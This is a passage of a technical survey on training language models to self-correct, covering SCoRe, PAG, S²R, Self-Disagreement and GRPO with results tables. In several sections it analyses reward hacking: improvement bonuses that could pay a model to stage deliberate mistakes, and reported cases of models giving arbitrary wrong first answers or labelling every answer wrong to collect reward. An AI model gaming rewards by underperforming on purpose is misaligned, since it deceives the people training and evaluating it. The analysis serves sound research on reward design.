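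Something similar happened on mazes even before this stage. On the 20 × 20 mazes, a model trained only on optimal paths got 62.2% right in a single pass, and one trained on backtracking data got 89.3%. The second model used the backtracking token in only about 6% of its outputs, and those outputs had stopped without reaching the goal, so the gain came from choosing better steps to begin with. After three rounds of fine-tuning on its own correct paths, this model reached 96.5% with 156 tokens. A model that Yang and colleagues trained on full search traces reached 95.2% but needed 3,677 tokens.

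### ASTRO: search traces in ordinary prose

Mathematics problems have no fixed list of legal moves, so a simple program can't generate the traces. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, had a language model build the search tree instead. At each point, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct proposed eight next steps. The value of a step was the share of 16 completions from it that reached the known answer. Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from game-playing programs, then chose the step with the highest

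Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found so far beyond that step, P is the probability the model gives it, N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of visits to that step, and c is a constant. The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried.

For each finished tree, a program picked one correct solution and up to two wrong ones with different answers. It wrote out a wrong solution to the end, went back to the last step the wrong and correct solutions shared, and continued from there. The language model turned the steps into prose. The program inserted the same question each time it went back: "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?" It also inserted this question after some correct steps, followed by a remark that the solution seemed correct, so that the question alone wouldn't indicate whether the steps were right.

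The final set held about 36,000 traces, including some direct solutions, and the traces contained about 27,000 returns to an earlier step. Kim, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on this set, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. A control model went through the same stages with the same number of examples from the same trees, but its examples were all direct solutions.

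| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned on direct solutions | 65.8% | 45.2% | 16.7% |
| Fine-tuned on search traces | 69.6% | 51.9% | 13.3% |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 60.5% | 27.1% |
| Search traces, then reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

(The paper also gives 16.3% for the search-trained model on AIME before reinforcement learning, which would erase most of its deficit there.)

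The full method gained 16.0 points on MATH-500, and the control gained 14.0. On the two other sets, the full method gained 26.9 and 20.0 points, and the control gained 23.0 and 17.1. Search traces therefore account for two to four points, and these might come partly from longer answers, since the comparison held the amount of training constant but not the amount of text generated at test time.

Kim, Goyal and colleagues also report that checkpoints that backtracked more scored higher, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Backtracking and scores both rose during reinforcement learning, so they would correlate even if backtracking didn't improve scores.

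It is hard for a model to learn from these traces where to return, because the program chose each return point knowing which branch would succeed, and the text includes no reason for returning to that step rather than another. A useful control would keep the same wrong branches and the same fixed question but send the trace back to a random earlier step. If accuracy did not fall, the model would have gained little from the choice of return point. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) joined wrong and right branches in much the same way for tasks with images, also with one fixed phrase at the join, so the same test would apply there.

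### The look of a search and the work of one

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that reasoning models often return to the same points, and that synthetic traces from actual search algorithms do too. A reader therefore can't tell from the repetition alone whether a model is searching or going in circles.

The written search can also be wrong while the answer is right. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a model that had learned tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning and wrote out plans several moves ahead. In one case, the model described a board with two O's and one empty square, when the actual board had one O and six empty squares. It still chose an optimal move. There are only two such examples, too few to show how common this is, but in both the model can't have based its move entirely on the written plan.

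*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal states without writing anything. It tracked which answer to a multiple-choice question the model favoured at each step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another. Of these switches, 52% ended on the right answer. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was moving away from a superficial match.

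## SCoRe: reinforcement learning over two attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids the distribution shift of fine-tuning on a fixed set of corrections, because the model revises answers it has just written. Kumar and colleagues built SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) on this idea. They found that plain reinforcement learning over two attempts still led to behavior collapse, so SCoRe adds a preparatory training stage and a reward bonus for improving on the first attempt.

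In each training episode, the model answers a problem, receives an instruction to correct any error, and answers again. A checker scores each answer 1 or 0, but the model is never given the scores.

In one published example, the trained model has to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and gives the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1, gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and gives the correct remainder, 3.

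### Why plain two-attempt training collapses

Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding only the second answer. Since the first earned no reward, they expected the gap between the two to widen. Instead, both answers improved, the gap stayed the same, and the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

If training rewards only the second answer, a model gets a reward of 1 whether it corrects a wrong answer or repeats a correct one. If training rewards both answers, repeating a correct answer gets 2 and correcting a wrong one gets 1. Only learning to correct itself will help the model on new problems that it gets wrong at first, but it can do just as well on the training problems by learning to answer them correctly the first time. The two attempts also share the same weights, so training that improves the second answer tends to improve the first.

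Repeating the first answer was also an improvement for Gemini 1.5 Flash, because its revisions initially made its answers worse. Before training, its accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, so copying every first answer would have recovered all 11.2 points without fixing any mistakes. Once a model mostly copies, it seldom produces a successful correction for the reward to reinforce.

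### Stage I: holding the first answer in place

Stage I trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the base model would write. It maximises the average of

r₂ − β₂ × KL(current first answers, base model's first answers),

where r₂ is the score of the second answer. On MATH, β₂ is 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary KL penalty that also applies.

If the penalty keeps first answers at about 52.6% accuracy, copying them can't lift second answers above that, so the model can only get more reward by writing second answers that improve on the first. The penalty also keeps the model making its typical mistakes in its first answers, which it can then practise correcting.

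However, Stage I doesn't require the model to use its first answer. The model could earn the same reward by ignoring that answer and solving the problem from scratch, using skill that the penalty keeps it from using on the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues give examples in which the model keeps the correct parts of a solution and changes only the faulty calculation, so it sometimes builds on its first answer. To measure how much the model relies on that answer, one could replace it with an unrelated one and see how much worse the second answer gets.

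### Stage II: a bonus for improvement

Stage II starts from the resulting model and rewards both answers. It also adds a bonus for progress between them, so the total reward, apart from a small KL penalty, is

r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁).

The table shows this total for three values of α.

| First answer | Second answer | α = 0 (no bonus) | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
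| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |

Without the bonus, the model gets the same reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one as for correcting a wrong answer. With α = 2, it gets the highest reward for correcting a wrong answer and loses a point for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

### Does the bonus pay for staged mistakes?

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, while two right answers earn 2. The correction therefore pays better whenever α is greater than 1, and a model trained on the total could profit from a staged mistake. Rewriting the total as

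(1 − α) × r₁ + (1 + α) × r₂

shows why: when α exceeds 1, a right first answer lowers the total for any given second answer.

The model would still have to recover from the mistake. Suppose that its second answer is right with probability q after a right first answer and with probability s after a staged wrong one. Staging then pays when

s > q − (α − 1) / (α + 1).

With α = 2, staging increases the model's expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of ending with the right answer by less than 33 percentage points. With α = 10, the limit is 82 points, so a model that keeps 95% of its right answers would get more reward from staging if it could recover more than 13% of the time.

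Kumar and colleagues did use α = 10, but the tokens of the first answer never receive the bonus. Each attempt is credited only with its own reward, which for the first answer is r₁. In reinforcement learning terms, the discount factor γ, which sets how much a later reward counts towards earlier actions, is zero. For a general γ, the credit for the first answer would be

r₁ + γ × [r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − αγ) × r₁ + γ × (1 + α) × r₂,

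so a right first answer reduces the credit only if αγ is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and training collapsed as before. Since αγ was 0.8, that run did not pay for staged mistakes either. The risky combination would be a large α with a γ well above zero, which they don't report trying.

With γ = 0 and α = 10, the bonus also has the same average effect as counting the second answer 11 times as heavily, relative to the first answer and the KL penalty. The first answer's reward, r₁, is already fixed when the model writes its second. After a wrong first answer, the second earns 11 if right and 0 if wrong. After a right first answer, it earns 1 if right and −10 if wrong. A right second answer therefore earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether or not the first answer was right, and the average update depends only on this difference. A run that multiplied r₂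 by 11 instead would show whether subtracting r₁ adds anything.

SCoRe's results show little sign of staging. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on the HumanEval programming problems, a difference of two problems out of 164.

The closest published case is in *PAG*, where Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer, check its answer and revise it only if the check finds a mistake. In one experiment, they removed the reward for the first answer and instead credited that answer with the reward for an accurate check. They report that this led the model to give arbitrary first answers, label them wrong, collect the reward for labeling them correctly, and then improve them. Their account isn't fully consistent, because they also report that the share of wrong answers the check caught fell to zero, whereas a check that labels almost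 every answer wrong would catch almost all of them.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing a model degrade its first answers so that it has something to correct, but they give no figures and don't say which reward caused it. They also reimplemented SCoRe with α = 10. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-attempt accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

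The Gemma result is less reassuring, since other reinforcement learning runs on the same data reached about 37%. SCoRe's first attempts also broke the required answer format about 5% of the time during training, compared with under 2% in every other run. The two-stage design could cause both problems, but so could the schedule, which spent half of Gemma's 100 training steps on Stage I, where first answers receive no reward.

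### Results on mathematics and code

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and tested it on 500 held-out problems. For code, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval. The table also includes Self-Refine, an earlier method that improves answers by prompting alone. Fix rates are calculated from the other results.

| Test and method | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain (points) | Fixed share | Broken share | Fix rate |
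|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, no training | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | −1.0 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% | 14.5% |
| HumanEval, no training | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 7.9% | 4.9% | 17.1% |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | −1.2 | 9.8% | 11.0% | 21.1% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 | 15.2% | 3.0% | 32.1% |

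On MATH, net gain rose by 15.6 points. Most of the increase, 14.4 points, came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (7 problems, down from 79). The other 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers (29 problems, up from 23).

The fix rate gives a somewhat better picture, because the trained model had fewer errors left to fix, and those were probably harder. It fixed 29 of 200 (14.5%), while the base model fixed 23 of 237 (9.7%). With samples this small, that difference could be chance. The evidence for a positive net gain is much stronger, since 29 fixes against 7 breaks is far from the even split that redrawing answers at random would give.

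The starting point depends heavily on the prompt. With no training, Self-Refine reduced the accuracy lost in revision from 11.2 points to 1.0, mostly by changing fewer correct answers to incorrect ones. SCoRe's instruction suggests that the model may have misunderstood the question, and an untrained model may take this as a reason to change a correct answer. A good part of the 15.6-point improvement therefore comes from overcoming the effect of the prompt.

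The result for code is better evidence of repair. Net gain rose by 9.2 points, of which 7.3 came from fixing more faulty programs and 1.9 from breaking fewer correct ones. The model fixed 25 of its 78 faulty programs, compared with 13 of 76 before training. The model doesn't see HumanEval's test cases, so it couldn't use a failed test to locate the error. The problems also came from a different dataset from the training tasks.

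SCoRe repaired 60.6% of the fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, about the same as Pair-SFT's 59.8%. Only SCoRe also did well on its own programs, which supports training on a model's current mistakes.

Most of SCoRe's gains come from the first revision. When Kumar and colleagues had the model make up to ten attempts at MATH problems, its accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. They had trained it on only two attempts, and suggest that later answers quickly become unlike anything in its training.

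### What each part contributes

Kumar and colleagues retrained the model on MATH with one component changed at a time.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

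The most important row is the one for single-attempt training, which reached 61.8%. Training over two attempts added only 2.6 points, or 13 problems, and required a second answer to every problem. If a developer can generate only one answer per problem, single-attempt training is the better choice.

Single-attempt training also reduced the loss from revision from 11.2 points to 2.4, although it included no revisions. Training on revision accounts for only the remaining 6.8 points of SCoRe's 15.6-point rise in net gain. The published table doesn't show how many answers were fixed and how many were broken in these results, so it can't show whether single-attempt training made the model more careful or just more likely to repeat its first answer.

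Removing either Stage I or the bonus reduces the net gain by about two points, or roughly ten problems. Each variant was trained only once, so their ranking is uncertain. There are no corresponding ablations for code, where a single-attempt control would be especially useful. SCoRe slightly lowered first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, and a model trained to answer once might have solved some of the 25 repaired programs on the first attempt.

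### Revision against more samples

Instead of revising its first answer, a model could generate another one independently. Kumar and colleagues compared these approaches on MATH, using the same total number of answers and a majority vote in both cases. One approach samples 2K answers independently, and the other samples K answers and revises each once. With 32 answers per problem, independent sampling raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and sampling with revision raised it by 10.5.

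This is a fairer test than comparing one answer with two, and the trained model passed it. However, the independent answers came from the SCoRe model. A developer who planned to vote among independent answers would train for a single attempt, which gave better first answers in the ablation, and the test didn't include voting among that model's answers. The budget also counts answers rather than tokens, although the model has to process the earlier answer as well as the question for each revision.

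### SCoRe on open models

Google DeepMind didn't release an official implementation of SCoRe, so Jiang and colleagues wrote one. They compared it with single-attempt training, plain two-attempt training and their own method, PAG. The table gives accuracy on the same 500 MATH problems before and after revision, averaged over 32 responses per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
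|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% | 76.0% → 76.1% |
| Single attempt only | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 79.5% → 80.2% |
| Two attempts, plain | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 80.0% → 81.2% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 79.5% → 81.5% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 80.3% → 82.3% |

SCoRe had a net gain of 2.0 to 3.2 points on all three models, consistent with the original result. However, the original advantage over plain two-attempt training did not replicate, as final accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points, with SCoRe higher on one model and lower on the other two.

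Plain training made the smallest model change its answers less and less often, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but the model finished with a net gain of 1.9 points. Revision can therefore still help when a model rarely changes its answers, as long as the few changes it makes are well chosen.

Jiang and colleagues' reimplementation differs from the original in several ways. They used α = 1, which gives a correction the same total reward as two right answers, and report that 5 and 10 gave no improvement. They say they trained without KL regularization and mention no exception for Stage I, which depends on a KL penalty. Their untrained models also lost at most 2.1 points when they revised, compared with 11 in the original. SCoRe's largest source of improvement was recovering that loss, which models like these barely have.

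### Checking before revising

SCoRe always has the model answer twice, even when the first answer was right. In PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), the model first checks its solution step by step and ends with a verdict. It writes a new answer only if the verdict is that the solution is wrong. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and each check gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the checker's. There is also a bonus for improvement between answers.

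As in SCoRe, each turn receives only its own reward, which Jiang and colleagues found essential. When they also rewarded the check for the revised answer, the model learned to declare every answer wrong, because that always led to another attempt. It learned to declare every answer correct when they rewarded only the last output, so the system became an ordinary single-attempt model.

After training with PAG, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 94.2% of its right answers on the MATH problems, up from 57.8%, and 76.4% of its wrong ones, up from 14.3%. Some of this improvement probably comes from learning to give a clear verdict at all, because an untrained checker that always chose "right" or "wrong" would be unlikely to do so badly on both kinds of answer.

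Jiang and colleagues don't give fix rates, but their figures set limits on them:

1. The 7B model's first answers were right on 80.3% of problems and wrong on 19.7%.
2. The check caught 76.4% of the wrong answers, or 15.1% of all problems.
3. It also wrongly rejected 5.8% of the right answers, or 4.7% of all problems.
4. Net gain was 2.0 points, so the fixed share must lie between 2.0%, if revision broke nothing, and 6.7%, if it broke every answer that the check wrongly rejected.

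The fix rate is therefore between 10% and 34%, and the model repaired between 13% and 44% of the errors it caught. For the 1.5B model, the same calculation gives a fix rate between 8% and 22%, with 12% to 34% of caught errors repaired. Even at the upper bounds, both models repaired less than half of the errors they caught. Once a model has learned to check its answers well, finding a better answer becomes the harder part of self-correction, whereas the survey by Kamoi and colleagues had identified reliable feedback as the bottleneck.

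The check can also help without any revision. When the 1.5B model answered each MATH problem several times and picked the answer it rated most likely to be correct, it beat majority voting by about one point. The 7B model gained about 1.5 points this way on AIME 2024. Jiang and colleagues also trained a version of the check on its own. It scored 78.1 on a separate verification benchmark when trained on answers from the current model, and 72.0 when trained on answers from the model before training. On-policy data therefore helps with checking as well as correcting.

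### Checks and retries in a single response

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model write its attempts and checks in one continuous response. They first fine-tune it on traces with up to four attempts, each followed by a check. The wrong answers in these traces come from the model itself, and harder problems get longer traces. The loss covers the checks and the final correct answer but not the wrong attempts.

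The model then undergoes reinforcement learning in one of two forms. The outcome version gives the whole response +1 or −1 based on its last answer. The process version scores each attempt and each check separately, then compares each score with the average for other attempts or checks made in the same situation. For example, it compares a second attempt that follows a failed attempt and an accurate check only with other second attempts that follow the same sequence. A model that failed its first attempt on purpose would therefore lose the reward for that attempt and gain no advantage on the second.

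Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 51.0% to 81.6% on the 500 MATH problems after fine-tuning, then reached 84.4% with the outcome version and 83.4% with the process version. It is unclear how much of the rise after fine-tuning comes from learning correction. Fine-tuning the same model on the solutions that come with the MATH problems gave only 58.0%, but fine-tuning on the same amount of data from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model that writes long traces, gave 80.2%. Traces built specially for correction were therefore only slightly better than ones copied from a reasoning model. The copied traces probably contain checks and corrections of their own, so this comparison can't separate the value of correction from that of longer reasoning.

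Ma and colleagues measured the fix rate and the share of right answers that revision breaks. For this model, both versions of reinforcement learning raised the fix rate noticeably and reduced the damage to right answers. These results are more direct evidence of correction than the accuracy scores, but the size of the effect is unclear because Ma and colleagues plot the values without stating them.

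Ma and colleagues also found that the way a model checks its work affects how many mistakes it catches. Models tend to check by solving the problem again. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this, it approved 91.2% of right first answers but rejected only 56.7% of wrong ones. After training on checks that tested the answer in another way, such as by substituting it back into the problem, it approved 82.8% of right answers and rejected 68.0% of wrong ones. They chose this kind of check despite its lower overall accuracy because, they argued, re-solving stays too close to the original reasoning.

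A verdict can be correct even when the check behind it makes no sense. In one of their examples, the question is whether a dollar store sells chlorine. The trained model answers "False", writes that this is "not necessarily incorrect", and then concludes that the answer is incorrect. It repeats the same answer and check before switching to "True". A reward for the last answer or for the verdict doesn't favor a sound argument over this one.

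In *ReVISE* (2025), the model either finishes or writes a special "refine" token and then revises its answer. The token replaces a written verdict. Revising scored higher than both stopping at the token and discarding the first answer to sample a new one, which suggests that the model makes use of its first attempt. However, the new answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while the revisions used the most likely token each time, so that comparison slightly favours revision. Training also improved first-attempt accuracy significantly.

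The method learns from a fixed set of examples with at most two turns, so it can't continue beyond a second answer. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train small models on both the first program and its revision. One of its baselines keeps the first program fixed and trains only the revision. This prevents the model from learning to plant mistakes in the first program and then fix them, but it also prevents first programs from improving.

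### Training a model to judge objections

Abbasloo and Cheng change what comes between the two answers. In their method, Self-Disagreement, the model answers a problem and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer and proposes an alternative, even if the first answer was right. It then returns to its original role, judges whether the alternative is correct, and gives a final answer. Training rewards the first answer, the judgment and the final answer, but never the objection, so the model has no incentive to write weak objections.

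The reward is set up so that the model gains nothing extra by starting with a wrong answer. A right first answer, a correct ruling on the objection and a right final answer score 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. If the first answer and the objection are both wrong, a right final answer counts double, so the total is again 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. If the first answer is wrong and the objection is right, the total is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The model also receives equal penalties for giving up a right answer and for refusing a right objection.

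The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks, before and after each model faced its own objection.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% → 50.0% | 27.0% → 19.9% |
| Single attempt only | 54.1% → 50.1% | 37.0% → 23.1% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% → 53.2% | 32.9% → 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% → 55.9% | 36.9% → 37.8% |

Self-Disagreement has the best final accuracy, but revision adds only 0.3 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. The untrained models lost 3.3 and 7.1 points when they revised, so the main effect of training on revision was to stop this loss. Someone who wanted only the most accurate answer could skip the objection and keep nearly all of the accuracy gained from training.

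SCoRe also reduced the loss on both models in this test. But each model was answering its own objections, and weaker objections would also reduce the loss. To control for this, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answers and the same objections, written by 17 challengers. SCoRe then had a small and mixed effect on how often the models kept right answers. Against wrong objections, Qwen3-8B kept 53.4% of the right answers before training and 49.6% after SCoRe, while Gemma-2 9B kept 24.8% before and 31.9% after. This doesn't contradict the original results, since SCoRe's training includes a general request to look for errors but no arguments for a specific wrong answer.

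Self-Disagreement raised the figure to 89.4% for both models, but it also made them less likely to accept a valid correction. When the first answer was wrong and the objection was right, the untrained Qwen model ended on the right answer 84.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the trained one. With the two situations weighted equally, Qwen's average rose from 68.7% to 73.8%. Abbasloo and Cheng also told the untrained model to keep its first answer unless the objection proved it wrong, but even the strongest such instruction raised the average only to 70.3%. Training therefore did more than make the model reluctant to change its answer, though the improvement came entirely from defending right answers.

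## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

SCoRe and similar methods score a first answer and a revision separately. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn by a simpler procedure, in which the model writes one long trace, a checker scores only the final answer, and training makes traces that reached a correct answer more probable. The reward does not depend on any checking or backtracking along the way, so if the model learns to recover from mistakes, it does so only because recovering leads to more correct answers.

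### Comparing traces within a group

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Each training step has four parts:

1. The current model writes several traces for the same question.
2. A checker gives each trace a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each trace receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
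4. The update raises the probability of every token in traces with a positive advantage and lowers it in traces with a negative one.

The advantage of trace i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight traces and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right trace gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second model about as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need that second model.

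To keep any one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL(current policy, reference policy),

where ρ is the probability of the trace under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Once ρ has moved past the limit set by ε in the favoured direction, moving it further earns nothing.

DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model. In each of the 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 traces for each of 32 questions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and on the format of the response. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

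The model learns nothing from a group whose traces are all right or all wrong, because no trace scored higher than the others. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 has only about a 15% chance of containing a right answer. For a problem it solves 99% of the time, the group has the same chance of containing a wrong answer.

### Credit for an error and its repair

Suppose that one of the two correct traces above contains no mistakes, while in the other the model writes "7 × 8 = 54", retracts it and continues from 56. Every token in both traces gets an advantage of +1.73, including the false 54. In a third trace, the model might repair three mistakes but miss a fourth and get the final answer wrong. That trace's advantage is −0.58, so the update makes the three good repairs less likely along with the rest of the trace.

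Training on many traces can still teach the model to recover from errors. Suppose that after a certain error, the model reaches the right answer 50% of the time if it retracts the error and 5% of the time if it builds on it. Traces with the retraction then receive more reward on average, so training makes the model more likely to retract that error. If the model writes a retraction but continues as if it hadn't, its chance stays at 5%, and the reward neither encourages nor discourages the retraction.

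Traces that never contain the error do even better than traces that repair it, so the same training also makes the error rarer and gives the model fewer chances to practise repairing it. Kim and colleagues address this with failure prefixes, which start every trace after a likely error, so the model often has to recover to earn the reward.

One advantage of outcome-only training over SCoRe's bonus for improvement is that it doesn't reward a model for making mistakes just to correct them. A trace that recovers from a mistake never receives more reward than a clean one, so a staged mistake only puts the answer at risk. SCoRe's bonus could reward staged mistakes if a developer applied it carelessly.

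### The "aha moment"

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero developed self-reflection by itself. In the paper's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model works on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, rearranges, writes "wait" three times, calls this "an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The published excerpt is weak evidence of error correction because the algebra before the "wait" is correct, the algebra after it repeats the same steps, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer.

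The report also counts ten reflective words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "mistake". Their total count rose five- to sevenfold during training, but responses also grew longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model on MATH problems and found that both right and wrong answers had become about eight times as long. If DeepSeek counted words per response, reflective words may have made up no larger a share of the text than before.

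The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Length alone can't explain this pattern, but the spike may be partly due to a higher length limit. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

The critics' main reply was that the behavior was already there before any reinforcement learning. They ran the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions and found a fair amount of self-reflection. One response reads, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This is unsurprising given DeepSeek's account of the pretraining data. The company says that it added no synthetic data, but that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI models and a significant amount of reasoning text.

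Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent. But in the critics' comparison described earlier, reflective responses were no more accurate on nearly half of the questions, about as expected if reflection made no difference. The critics allow that reflection could still help during training by leading the model to try more approaches, even if it does little for the finished model.

### Longer traces without better ones

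Part of the growth in length can come from the algorithm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that the usual form of GRPO divides each trace's contribution to the loss by the trace's length. In the example of eight traces, this spreads a wrong trace's −0.58 over all its tokens, so each token in a 10,000-token trace gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 1,000-token trace gets. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and a model can drift towards long, fruitless second-guessing on the problems it fails.

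Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched GRPO's accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter. Length still rose with reward early in training under both versions, so the bias explains only some of the growth.

Wrong traces can also be long because the model keeps trying to extend or patch a flawed beginning. *Re²* (2026) reports that traces grew during training with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, through more self-reflection, error correction and switching between strategies. It found this patching in many of the long failed traces. *FoE* (2026) finds that self-reflection corrects very few of the errors in a trace. *Re²* therefore trains the model to abandon a flawed trace and solve the problem again from the start.

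### The habits a model starts with

The critics' finding raises the question of how much a model's starting behavior limits what reinforcement learning can do. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* compared two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by training each on the number puzzle Countdown for 250 steps, using PPO with a reward for solving the puzzle. Both models started with similarly low scores. Qwen's responses became longer and more accurate from about step 30, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama.

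Before training, Qwen already showed all four habits (checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target) more often than Llama. Size alone didn't produce these habits, since even Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked. But the two families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the habits caused the gap.

The researchers therefore taught Llama the habits before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it briefly on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen combinations of the habits. When these solutions included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. In two control sets, the reasoning section was either empty or filled with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real solutions. Llama finished at only 30–35% after fine-tuning on these, so extra length alone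 wasn't enough.

Another set contained only wrong solutions that still showed the habits. Llama primed on these did as well as Llama primed on correct solutions. Fine-tuning probably only has to make the model try backtracking and checking sometimes, because reinforcement learning can then reward the attempts that lead to correct answers.

This result is weaker evidence about repairing mistakes than it may seem. A Countdown solution can miss the target even if all its arithmetic is correct, so backtracking often means leaving a dead end rather than correcting an error. The experiment doesn't show that a model would do equally well after priming on false calculations that it never retracts. In *Shape of Thought*, described earlier, uncorrected flawed reasoning lowered accuracy, although no reinforcement learning followed.

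### Installing a behavior and reinforcing it later

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. DeepSeek's batches held 512 traces. If a model recovers from an error in one trace out of 10,000, about one batch in 20 contains a recovery. If it recovers in one trace out of 20, each batch contains about 25 recoveries. A short stage of fine-tuning that raises the rate this much gives reinforcement learning regular examples to learn from, even if most of the early attempts at recovery fail.

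Reinforcement learning then strengthens some of the installed habits and weakens others. When the priming data for Llama contained all four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking and reduced the other two. When the data paired just one of those two with backtracking, the model kept that habit. A model can also keep a habit after it stops putting it into words. Late in its training, Qwen stopped remarking, for example, that a product was too high, and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

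Kou and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can remove a habit the model learned through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write the word once in about three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had run into the length limit, which could have favoured shorter text, but the word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit.

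The two results are consistent if the model kept the habits that helped it. In Countdown, backtracking reaches solutions that a single path misses, whereas starting sentences with "Wait" in an already correct solution may not help. This explanation could be tested by training a model to write "Wait" equally often before real repairs and before correct steps, then checking which uses survive reinforcement learning.

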